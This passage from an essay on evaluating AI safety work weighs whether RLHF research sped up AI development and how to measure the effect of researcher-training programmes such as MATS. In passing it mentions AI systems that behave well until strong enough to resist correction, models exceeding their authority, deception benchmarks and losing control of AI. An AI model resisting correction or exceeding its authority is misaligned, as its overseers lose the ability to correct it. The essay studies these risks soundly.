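4. If research removes hazard at a constant rate $\sigma$, then $e^{-12\sigma} = 0.356$ and $\sigma = 0.086$. Each month of research therefore removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

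This calculation uses no experimental data. If the forecasters had said 60 percent instead of 40 for the stricter regime, the same steps would give about 3.6 percent a month, a little over 40 percent of the fitted value. Gan finds that a regulator can't keep both a particular limit on monthly risk and a 12-month limit on delay if research is less than 57 percent as productive as the fitted value. With the rest of the model unchanged, the regulator therefore couldn't keep both limits at the lower figure.

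A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), examines whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capabilities research. In one scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. This result does not corroborate the first paper, because both papers use the same 8.3 percent figure. Gan describes the numbers in both papers as consequences of the forecasters' judgments, not estimates. The models are still useful for showing which unknown quantity a policy depends on most.

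Benchmark results can't yet replace those judgments. To use the 85 percent reduction in the deception gap, we would need to know how much a change in that score alters the chance of losing control of AI. Nobody has measured that effect, which is $\beta$ in the equation for proxies.

### Acting without knowing whether the effect is good

If safety research can also speed up dangerous development or give false reassurance, a researcher may not know even whether her effect is good or bad. Karnofsky discussed this on the 80,000 Hours Podcast. He agreed that people who aim for something small in scope can be more confident, perhaps 60 to 40, that they are doing good. Of the very large effects that draw most people to AI, he said: "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49." He thinks people are "always going to be prone to overestimate how robustly good our actions are", and he accepts that his own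 "ultimate impact on the utilons or whatever" may turn out to be harmful. (Utilons are imaginary units of good.)

He nevertheless called AI safety a great cause and said that he was excited to work in it. One argument for this is that a small advantage is worth a lot when the stakes are enormous. Suppose someone's work has a 50.5 percent chance of doing an amount of good $V$ and a 49.5 percent chance of doing equal harm. Its expected value is

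$$0.505V - 0.495V = 0.01V$$

which is large if $V$ is the survival of millions of people. But the argument is fragile. If the possible harm were just over 2 percent larger than the possible good, the expected value would be negative, and nobody can estimate either of them that precisely.

A researcher who is unsure whether her work will make AI systems safer doesn't escape that uncertainty by refusing to do it. Companies will go on building AI systems whether or not she helps to test them, and she has no more reason to be sure that her absence would do good. She can also choose work with a more limited downside. A test that finds a model exceeding its authority gives the developer a reason to hold it back. The main danger is that people will trust a result that shows no problems too much, and she can reduce it by publishing the number of trials and the conditions they covered. A training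 method that also makes models more capable could do more harm, and the harm would be harder to undo, so she has more reason to seek evidence about its side effects before releasing it.

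## The dispute over what research on human feedback caused

OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the process. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, to imitate them. This step is ordinary supervised training. The contractors then ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 requests, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their preferences. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the first model by trial and error until the second model scored its answers higher.

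Researchers worried about AI safety did much of the work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some of their colleagues think it did more harm than good, because it also made AI more useful and profitable. Its overall effect is hard to judge because it was developed only once, many people contributed to it, and companies hold most of the evidence.

### Why safety researchers developed it

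Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work at OpenAI, thought the simplest plausible way to make AI do what people want was to train it to act in ways that people judge to be good. He expected this to have problems with very capable systems, because people can't always tell whether an action is good, and a system might behave well only until it was strong enough to resist correction. But before 2017 most researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in its deeper problems. He wanted to get the basic method working so that research on those problems could start.

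The first project, in 2017, trained simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. A trial with language models that year looked unpromising. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving started a larger team at OpenAI, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Ryan Lowe later led the effort to use the method in OpenAI's products. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

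### Days or months

Christiano defended this work in early 2023. He argued that researchers learn more about how a method fails by building it than by speculating, and that several more ambitious safety proposals use the same technical parts. He thought the work did little harm, because supervised training worked nearly as well and other people would have developed RLHF once it became valuable.

In a footnote added later, he guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, and had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days. They cover only his own contribution, not all the effects of RLHF research.

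Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and that together these led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, so his estimate for RLHF alone would be between $5 billion and $10 billion.

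Christiano objected that Habryka's way of counting would explain far more than there was to explain. OpenAI's existence, better chips, decisions at Google and the release of GPT-3 all affected investment too, and their shares of the variation have to add up to 100 percent. This is right about shares, but Habryka was estimating an effect, and the effects of separate causes can add up to more than the whole, as they did for the senators who banned lead paint. Christiano later made a similar correction himself. If $k$ independent causes each raise or lower investment by $x$, the standard deviation of the total is

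$$x\sqrt{k}$$

With 100 independent causes of $10 billion each, the standard deviation of the total is $100 billion. Each cause explains only 1 percent of the variance but still moves investment by $10 billion.

Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing on the amount of new investment than on its effect. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 percent, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. Another commenter thought the total was far too high. If it was really $100 billion, $10 billion would be a 10 percent increase. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the new money was going more directly into building very capable AI than most AI investment does.

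### How much RLHF added to supervised training

If OpenAI could have made an equally successful chatbot with supervised training alone, RLHF deserves little of the credit or blame for ChatGPT. In OpenAI's tests, contractors compared InstructGPT with a model of the same size trained only to imitate example answers, and they preferred InstructGPT's answers 73 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. This is a real gain, but the other model was not trained on the contractors' rankings. A fairer comparison would use a model trained on those rankings by a method other than RLHF.

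OpenAI released something like that rival. A blog's copy of OpenAI's documentation, *openai models overview gpt 3 vs 4* (2023), says that text-davinci-002, a supervised model, has "similar capabilities" to text-davinci-003, which used RLHF. According to details from OpenAI in the forum post *Update to mysteries of mode collapse*, the supervised model learned from human-written examples and from earlier models' answers that people had rated 7 out of 7. Since both models relied on human ratings, comparing them shows only what reinforcement learning added to the ratings. The two models may also have differed in other ways.

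In the 2024 podcast episode *John Schulman*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, whether outsiders could have made it with OpenAI's public tools. Schulman thought several rounds of supervised training, with people editing the model's answers each time, could have come "pretty close", though the work would have been "non-trivial". He also thought an earlier OpenAI model would have come fairly close if someone had put it in a chat window. Like ChatGPT, that model was trained with RLHF, so his second remark suggests that the chat format mattered, as Christiano had argued, but doesn't help separate the effects of RLHF from those of supervised training.

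Average quality may be the wrong thing to compare. Habryka thought RLHF mattered most for stopping a chatbot from saying things that would embarrass its owner. In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot insulted and threatened some users, and he took this as a sign of what a product without RLHF would be like. But the claim that Microsoft had not used RLHF was an outsider's guess, and others blamed poor training data.

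A company could settle much of this dispute by training one version of a model with RLHF and another with a different method, on the same budget for human labour, and assigning users to each at random. Comparing the share of users who came back and the rate of harmful answers would show how much commercial value RLHF added. No such trial appears to be public.

### How long others would have taken

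Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, replied to Christiano's claim about replaceability in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). The reply quotes his remark that it had become "increasingly overdetermined that people would have done it" and objects that few researchers work at the frontier of AI, so obvious ideas can go unused. For example, players of the text game AI Dungeon knew that language models do better when prompted to reason step by step, a few years before the technique became widely known.

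Habryka pointed to the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which he gave as a year and a half. It was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. He also thought that Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, was the only other laboratory working on capabilities that had its own RLHF system. But DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, two months before ChatGPT came out. However, Irving was one of its senior researchers, so Sparrow is poor evidence of what DeepMind would have done without OpenAI's work.

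There is also evidence for a short delay. The InstructGPT paper cites earlier studies, several of them by other groups, that used human feedback to train systems for translation, dialogue and summarising. Training the largest InstructGPT model with RLHF took less than 2 percent of the computing power that GPT-3 had needed, so the computing power required would hardly have stopped a rival. And by early 2022 Google had a conversational model, LaMDA, that didn't use RLHF, which suggests that a popular chatbot could have been built without it.

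Internal records from Google, Meta or Microsoft from 2020 to 2022 would be better evidence than any of this. An evaluator using process tracing would look in them for dated plans to train a general assistant on human ratings, and would check whether the planners got the idea from OpenAI.

Conjecture adds that even a small speedup matters, because AI progress is exponential and early gains compound. This is only partly right. If capability grows at a constant rate $g$, and a discovery multiplies it once by $1+\varepsilon$, every later level of capability arrives sooner by

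$$\frac{\ln(1+\varepsilon)}{g}$$

Suppose capability doubles every year and the discovery adds 2 percent to it. The dangerous level then arrives about ten days sooner, whether it was five years away or twenty, even though the gap in capability widens over time. Conjecture's worry makes more sense if the discovery permanently raises the rate of growth, for instance by attracting investors who stay. If the rate rises by 2 percent and the dangerous level was ten years away, it arrives about ten weeks sooner.

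Conjecture also warns that if every safety researcher excused a small speedup, the speedups would add up. They would, but so would the benefits of the research, so each piece of work should be judged by whether its benefits outweigh its harms. Replaceability reduces both. If someone else would have developed RLHF six months later, Christiano's team brought its harms and any benefits forward by six months. Habryka complained that people had defended RLHF research by saying both that it made a difference to safety and that it would have happened anyway. Christiano answered that doing something sooner and more cleanly is still a benefit.

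### Whether earlier attention did harm

ChatGPT made AI famous, reaching 100 million monthly users within two months, as estimated by the bank UBS. Christiano thought that bringing this attention forward by a week was not a major harm and might even be good. Otherwise, he argued, people would have gone on underestimating AI, and progress would have been slower at first but more sudden later, when the systems were more dangerous. He expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems close to that point.

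Conjecture replied that nobody can draw a clear line between revealing what a model can already do and making it more capable, because once a company knows about an ability, it builds the next model around it. Habryka worried more about Google and Microsoft joining the race, because he considered them less careful than the laboratories then in the lead and expected regulation to be harder once both had committed themselves to AI. Another participant in the discussion suggested that regulation would instead become easier, because large companies might welcome rules that hurt smaller competitors and a startled public would support those rules.

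The physicist Michael Nielsen sides with the critics. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, praised Christiano's honesty but thought he had only partly faced up to how much his work would hasten dangerous AI. Nielsen (2025), in the talk *ASI existential risk*, argues generally that work on controlling AI makes AI much easier to sell. He accepts that such work reduces some risks, but he thinks the main danger is the power that advanced AI will give its users, even if it obeys them perfectly. The talk doesn't discuss RLHF by name or estimate how much time was lost, and no retrospective from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured the lost time.

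ChatGPT's effects would be hard to measure because the whole world saw it at once, leaving no comparison group. An evaluator could compare the budgets companies had approved before November 2022 with the revised ones, and do the same for safety teams and draft laws. That would show how much ChatGPT changed each, but people would still disagree about whether a new law made up for a faster race to develop AI.

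### How much later safety work depended on it

The best-documented effects of RLHF are its direct benefits. On tasks where the answer should have come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It also produced about 25 percent fewer toxic answers when asked to be respectful. But it was no less biased, and it produced more toxic answers than GPT-3 when asked for them. These are ordinary failures, and fixing them is little evidence of whether a much more capable system would escape control.

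Christiano's case depends more on later research. One proposal that builds on RLHF would have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. To find out how much such work gained from RLHF, an evaluator could ask the researchers which experiments they could not have run without it, and check their answers against the methods they used.

Christiano himself gave a good argument that the gain was small. Most of the follow-up work failed with models of GPT-3's size and started to work only with later ones. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need. Safety researchers could therefore have left RLHF to others and spent those years on something that worked at a smaller scale.

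Other critics say that RLHF hides a model's problems without fixing them, which could make later safety research harder. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that companies would have hidden the problems in cruder ways if RLHF had not been available.

### Working the estimate

A rough calculation shows which of these disagreements matter most. Let $W$ be the number of weeks by which ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward, and $q$ the share of that due to RLHF. Let $S$ be the number of weeks by which RLHF put safety research ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Finally, let $f$ be the chance that nobody else would have supplied RLHF in time to have the same effects. If a week of lost time cancels a week of safety progress, the expected gain in preparation before powerful AI arrives is

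$$f\,(S - qW)$$

The values of $W$ below are the midpoints of the two men's ranges, and 50 percent is the smallest share Habryka would attribute to RLHF. The other numbers are invented. Neither man estimated $S$, so both cases use two weeks.

| Assumption | Closer to Christiano | Closer to Habryka | Christiano's result if only this changes | Habryka's result if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
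| *f*, chance that nobody else would have supplied RLHF | 25% | 75% | +1.1 weeks | −1.0 weeks |
| *q*, share of ChatGPT's effect due to RLHF | 20% | 50% | +0.2 weeks | −0.3 weeks |
| *W*, time by which ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward | 2.5 weeks | 12 weeks | −0.1 weeks | +0.6 weeks |
| Result with all the assumptions in the column | +0.4 weeks | −3.0 weeks | | |

Only $W$ can change the sign of the answer by itself. People argued at length about whether others would have developed RLHF, but that question affects only $f$, which multiplies the good and the harm alike and so changes only the size of the answer, unless rivals would have built the product but not done the safety research. In that case $f$ differs for the harm and the benefit. With Habryka's other numbers, values of 25 percent for the harm and 75 percent for the benefit give a net effect of exactly zero.

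The result also depends on the invented figure of two weeks. RLHF did more good than harm if $S$ is more than half a week on assumptions closer to Christiano's, or more than six weeks on those closer to Habryka's. Anyone trying to settle the dispute should therefore study how much ChatGPT changed the pace of AI development and how much safety research gained from RLHF before looking further into rivals' plans.

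The calculation also leaves out what may have been a larger effect. Dario Amodei, who was Christiano's manager at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, has said that the whole reason for building larger language models there was that the existing ones weren't capable enough for RLHF. A colleague added that the safety team had also wanted to forecast AI trends. If they remember correctly, wanting to do RLHF helped bring about GPT-3. Habryka guessed that GPT-3 had increased AI investment more than the step from it to its immediate successor did. Christiano also thinks the case for harm is stronger for safety researchers' part in training language models than for RLHF. But a motive recalled years later doesn't show that OpenAI would have kept its models small without it. Budget requests from 2018 and 2019 might show what other reasons the company had.

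## Evaluating programmes that train AI safety researchers

Programmes that train AI safety researchers are much easier to evaluate than RLHF. Many admit a new group every few months, reject most applicants, and keep the applicants' scores, so an evaluator could find out what happened to the people who just missed a place.

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, audited what 17 of these programmes publish about their results. She used AI to search for the claims, then checked every figure against the programme's own page. By her count, funders have put at least $70 million into such programmes.

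| What the programme publishes | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, such as rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats about method beside the headline figure | 2 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |

One of her examples is BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety and has raised $35 million. It says a quarter of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, without defining the term or saying how many graduates it asked. She found that the richest organisations tended to publish the least detail. AI Safety Camp, which spends $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full.

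The audit shows what programmes publish, which may be less than what they or their funders know. The funder Coefficient Giving has done several detailed investigations of one programme, MATS, but has never released them, so outsiders can't check or learn from them. The audit prompted ML4Good, which was not among the 17, to publish an assessment it had written for a funding application. ML4Good says the assessment gives a response rate, a full cost per outcome and an allowance for people who didn't reply. ML4Good has no comparison group yet, but aims to have one for its next cohort.

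### What a placement adds

Most programmes count placements, meaning alumni who now work in AI safety. Thomas-Walters points out that a placement adds a researcher to the field only if the person would not have entered it without the programme and no one equally good would have taken the post.

Suppose a programme truthfully reports that 100 of its alumni found jobs in AI safety. If 60 of them would have found such jobs anyway, the programme changed the careers of the other 40. If the employers of 30 of those 40 would otherwise have hired someone equally good, the field has gained 10 researchers.

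The calculation is different for people who start organisations, because they create jobs instead of filling them. MATS, a 12-week fellowship in Berkeley and London that pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors, says that 10 percent of fellows who finished before 2025 have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. An evaluator would have to ask whether each start-up's money and staff would otherwise have gone to safety work elsewhere.

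### What alumni can say

MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, and 72 of them, or 46 percent, replied. Of those who replied, 49 percent were working on AI alignment or control, roughly the effort to make AI systems do what people intend and to limit the damage if they don't. Another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. MATS adds the two groups and reports 78 percent. About 85 alumni did not reply, so the true share could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of them was doing such work, to 90 percent, if all of them were.

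MATS also asked what would have happened without the programme. Again 78 percent gave the favourable answer, this time that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened. Combining the two answers hides how many people said only "possibly", which anyone could say if they weren't certain they would have published anyway.

MATS was paying $4,800 a month in summer 2023, but 30 percent of alumni said they would have taken part unpaid. Thomas-Walters thinks people this keen are the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so MATS may be crediting the programme with results that come from its choice of participants. That is a reasonable suspicion, but people might also offer to work unpaid because they saw no other way into the field, which would suggest that they needed the programme.

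Ryan Kidd of MATS takes that second view. He says many rejected applicants are very proficient and can't find better options. The alternative to MATS, he says, is to apply for a grant, move to a research hub and hope a mentor answers emails. MATS could test this by finding out how often that route worked for the people it rejected.

A later survey is no better on this point. MATS collected 123 replies in 2025, and according to its working analysis, successful alumni were more likely to answer. The analysis is also inconsistent. In its table, 83 to 100 percent of each cohort are at AI safety organisations, but in the summary underneath, the range is 50 to 80 percent or more. Kidd says a new impact analysis is in preparation.

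AI Safety Camp forms teams, mostly of people new to the field, that work part-time on a research project. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp commissioned, estimates in several ways how many participants became safety researchers because of the camp. The results depend heavily on the method. The last column below applies the camp's cost, $60,000 to $300,000 for 100 participants, to each estimate.

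| Whom to count as a researcher the camp produced | Share | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Those who published on AI afterwards but never before | 21 of 101 | $2,900 to $14,400 |
| Those among them who plausibly changed career, leaving out experienced researchers | 8 of 101 | $7,600 to $38,000 |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | $3,600 to $18,000 |
| The same four, if the camp was pivotal for nobody who didn't reply | 4 of 249 | $37,000 to $187,000 |

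The highest cost is more than 60 times the lowest. Arb Research settled on a conversion rate of 5 to 10 percent, which seems a fair reading of the data. But someone who first published after the camp might have published without it, and without a comparison group, we can't tell how many would have. Two of the firm's directors had attended the camp, though the lead investigator worked independently of them.

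Asking participants about their plans before a programme starts gives better evidence of its effect. BlueDot's founders did this with a 2022 course on AI alignment, which took 342 students at £440 each. At the start, 18 of them were working on AI safety, and by 2024, 123 were. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had already said that they wanted to enter the field, while 20 had other plans or none. The course cost about £1,400 per newcomer, or £7,500 if only those 20 are counted. Even they may have entered the field for other reasons, because ChatGPT came out that November and changed many people's plans. Tracking the careers of the 108 applicants who were not offered a place would show how many people with similar interests moved into AI safety without the course.

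### What employers can say

Alumni can't say who else would have got their job because they never saw the other applications, but their employers did. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire someone, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if that person had not applied. The answer is still a judgement about something that didn't happen, but managers can base it on the runner-up's application.

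She found only one organisation that comes close to this. 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, noted that employers weren't otherwise considering 15 people it had recommended. MATS has interviewed employers about the skills they need, but it describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

Other evidence suggests that junior research posts are easy to fill. Weronika Żurek reviewed the field's shortages and found that it lacks senior mentors, experienced managers and grant-makers. Żurek also expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. People who run fellowships reply that leading organisations still compete fiercely for a small pool of productive staff. Both may be right about different posts. Thomas-Walters suggests settling the question with hiring data, such as how long vacancies stay open and how often employers readvertise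 them.

### The proposed cutoff study

Thomas-Walters proposes estimating how many alumni would have entered the field anyway by using regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above and just below an admission line. It suits these programmes because the order of applicants near the line is mostly luck. When a senior researcher went back over his ratings of 60 junior colleagues, the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. A half-point gap between two applicants is therefore weak evidence of which is better.

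The study would use scores that programmes already hold. Its main outcome would be whether each applicant was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a second measure. Researchers can find both outcomes on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, without relying on a survey. Thomas-Walters also wants someone who doesn't know which applicants got in to classify the careers, and wants the programme to publish its definitions and analysis plan before anyone sees the data. Otherwise a programme could run the study privately and release it only if the results were favourable.

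Applicants gave their details to get a place, not to take part in research. The programme would now need either their consent or a documented case that its interest in the study is legitimate. It should also replace names with codes and not report on any individual. Future application forms could ask for consent with a tick box.

Numbers are the main difficulty. Suppose half of the near-misses end up in AI safety, and the programme raises that to 60 percent. The usual sample-size formula, with the variance of a yes-or-no outcome put in, gives

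$$n \approx \frac{15.7 \times 0.55 \times 0.45}{0.1^2} \approx 390$$

people in each group. ML4Good runs eight-day courses for about 20 people at a time, and ARENA, a course in technical skills, takes about 30. If a cohort supplies 15 people on each side of the line, the study could reliably detect only a rise of about 50 percentage points.

Having 390 people on each side is enough only for a plain comparison of averages, which is valid only if scores near the cutoff don't predict success. If they do, the researchers have to fit a sloping line on each side, as in the example of the college entrance test. With evenly spread scores, the estimate at the end of such a line has four times the variance of a simple average, so the study would need about 1,560 people on each side. Thomas-Walters therefore wants programmes to pool their data. But pooling gives an average across very different courses,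 so researchers would learn little about any one of them.

Some programmes also have no single cutoff for admission. For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS received about 2,200 applications and made about 120 offers. On its main track, it used a score to choose the top 600 or so applicants, and then around 100 mentors each ranked the people who had applied to them. Passing the score cutoff therefore gave applicants only a chance of an offer. If one in ten of those who just passed got a place, a programme that raised participants' success rate by 10 percentage points would produce a gap of only 1 point between people just above and just below the cutoff. Detecting a 1-point gap takes 100 times as many people as detecting a 10-point gap. Comparing the last person each mentor accepted with the first one they turned down would be better. Four cohorts would supply about 400 such pairs, although some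 people rejected by one mentor will have joined another.

Another problem would remain however many applicants the study included. Many people who miss one programme attend another, so the study would compare MATS with ARENA or AI Safety Camp rather than with no programme. That comparison would help a funder choose between programmes, but not decide whether to support any of them.

The near-misses also compete with the fellows for the same jobs. If 100 fellows and 100 near-misses applied for 100 posts, each group would get 50 without the programme. If the programme helped the fellows win 60, the near-misses would get 40, and the study would report a gain of 20 percentage points even though the field had gained no researchers. French job seekers displaced one another in this way. The cutoff study therefore can't replace the question to employers.

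### The replies from programmes

Kidd's main objection is that MATS primarily aims to pick the strongest applicants and get them into useful work sooner, rather than to recruit people who would otherwise never have entered the field. In its 2024 survey, 10 percent of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months.

Thomas-Walters answered that this makes the study easier, because the date of someone's first job is public and researchers can compare it between fellows and near-misses. They would have to collect that date as well as her 18-month measure, though. If fellows typically find work after six months and near-misses after twelve, nearly everyone will have a job at 18 months and the programme will seem to have had no effect.

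A harder objection to cutoff studies came from someone who has rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good. In his experience, the best three students in a course of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined, so the course exists mainly for them. A cutoff study compares the fifteenth-ranked applicant with the sixteenth, so it doesn't measure the course's effect on those three.

Thomas-Walters thinks the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make the most difference to people near the admissions cutoff. Even if she is right, the top three could still be the main reason to run the course. If an outstanding researcher's career is worth 100 units and the course makes it 5 percentage points more likely, the expected gain is 5 units. For an ordinary career worth 5 units, an increase of 30 percentage points gains 1.5 units. She accepts that her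 design is better suited to helping a funder choose between 60 and 70 places than to deciding whether the programme should exist.

An evaluator has to examine the history of each exceptional case individually. A respondent to the MATS survey wrote that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS", which would be a large effect, given Apollo's work on deception in AI models. But according to Arb Research, AI Safety Camp's organisers count two of Apollo's founders and four of its staff among their own alumni. Both programmes may have been necessary for Apollo to exist. Dated messages between the founders and their first funding applications would show when they met and what they were planning before either programme began.

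Several people pointed out that a programme also screens candidates. Employers who see MATS on a CV know that a demanding mentor chose this person from many applicants, so they can spend less on their own search. Thomas-Walters agreed that this screening is a real service even if the programme changes nobody's career, and suggested asking employers what it would have cost them to find the same person without it.

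Finally, Kidd thinks there may be only a few years until AI matches people at most work, so every cohort matters. One commenter had proposed choosing among the best applicants by lottery for a single round. Kidd replied that mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, that weaker fellows would waste the mentors' time, and that the results would take 6 to 18 months to appear. Those are good reasons not to impose a lottery on mentors, but, as Thomas-Walters replied, they don't apply to a study of past applicants, which doesn't affect who gets in.

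A young or small programme may still be able to run a trial. Malengo, a charity that helps Ugandan school-leavers take degrees in Germany, had early results from a randomised trial after four years of work. *Malengo Impact Model Update, Fall 2025* (Haushofer and Nerland, 2025) reports that students were earning $843 a month more in their first year, adjusted for prices. A trial would be harder for an AI safety programme, because contributions to AI safety take longer to measure than income and volunteer mentors would have to accept participants chosen at random.

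### Whether a study would be worth its cost

A study takes money and attention that could go into training people. It is worth doing only if its result might change what somebody does. Evaluators can estimate the size of that benefit in advance.

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a programme works, in which case each dollar does 1 unit of good, and a 30 percent chance that it does nothing. The best alternative does 0.6 units per dollar for certain. Without more information the funder should back the programme, which is worth 0.7 on average. If a perfect study could first reveal the truth, the funder would back the programme when it works and the alternative when it doesn't, and could expect

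$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.88$$

The information is worth 0.18 units for every dollar the funder has to spend.

Real studies sometimes give wrong results. In the table, "works" means that the programme raises the share of applicants who enter the field from 50 to 60 percent. The funder switches to the alternative only if the study's result brings the chance that the programme works below 60 percent.

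| Study | Chance of a significant gain if the programme works | Chance if it doesn't | Expected good per dollar | Value of the study per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.70 | |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| 390 people in each group | 80% | 2.5% | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| 15 people in each group | 8% | 2.5% | 0.70 | 0 |

The larger study provides two thirds of the value of perfect information. If it finds no gain, the chance that the programme works falls from 70 to 32 percent, and the funder moves the money elsewhere. If a small study with 15 people in each group found no gain, the chance would fall only to 69 percent. The funder would keep funding the programme, so the small study has no value for this decision.

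With $10 million to give, the funder should be willing to spend up to about $1.5 million on the larger study. It could cost far less. One commenter suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to say what they are doing now, which would come to $39,000 for 780 people, plus the analysts' time. Waiting for the result need not do much harm either, since the funder can keep paying for the programme in the meantime. If the wait takes up six months of three years of steady funding, the result can still guide five sixths of the money, and its value falls from 0.12 to 0.10.

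These figures assume an unbiased study, which is optimistic because fellows and near-misses compete with each other. They also depend heavily on how much good the money would do elsewhere. Kidd doubts that a trial of MATS would change much, partly because most other ways of spending on AI safety already have plenty of money. If the next-best use of a dollar did only 0.2 units of good, a programme with a 32 percent chance of working would still be the better choice, and the study of 390 people in each group would be worth nothing to the funder.

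The study could still be useful to the programme. If it showed that fellows found work no sooner than people who narrowly missed a place, MATS would have reason to change what it does in its 12 weeks, even if no funding decisions changed.
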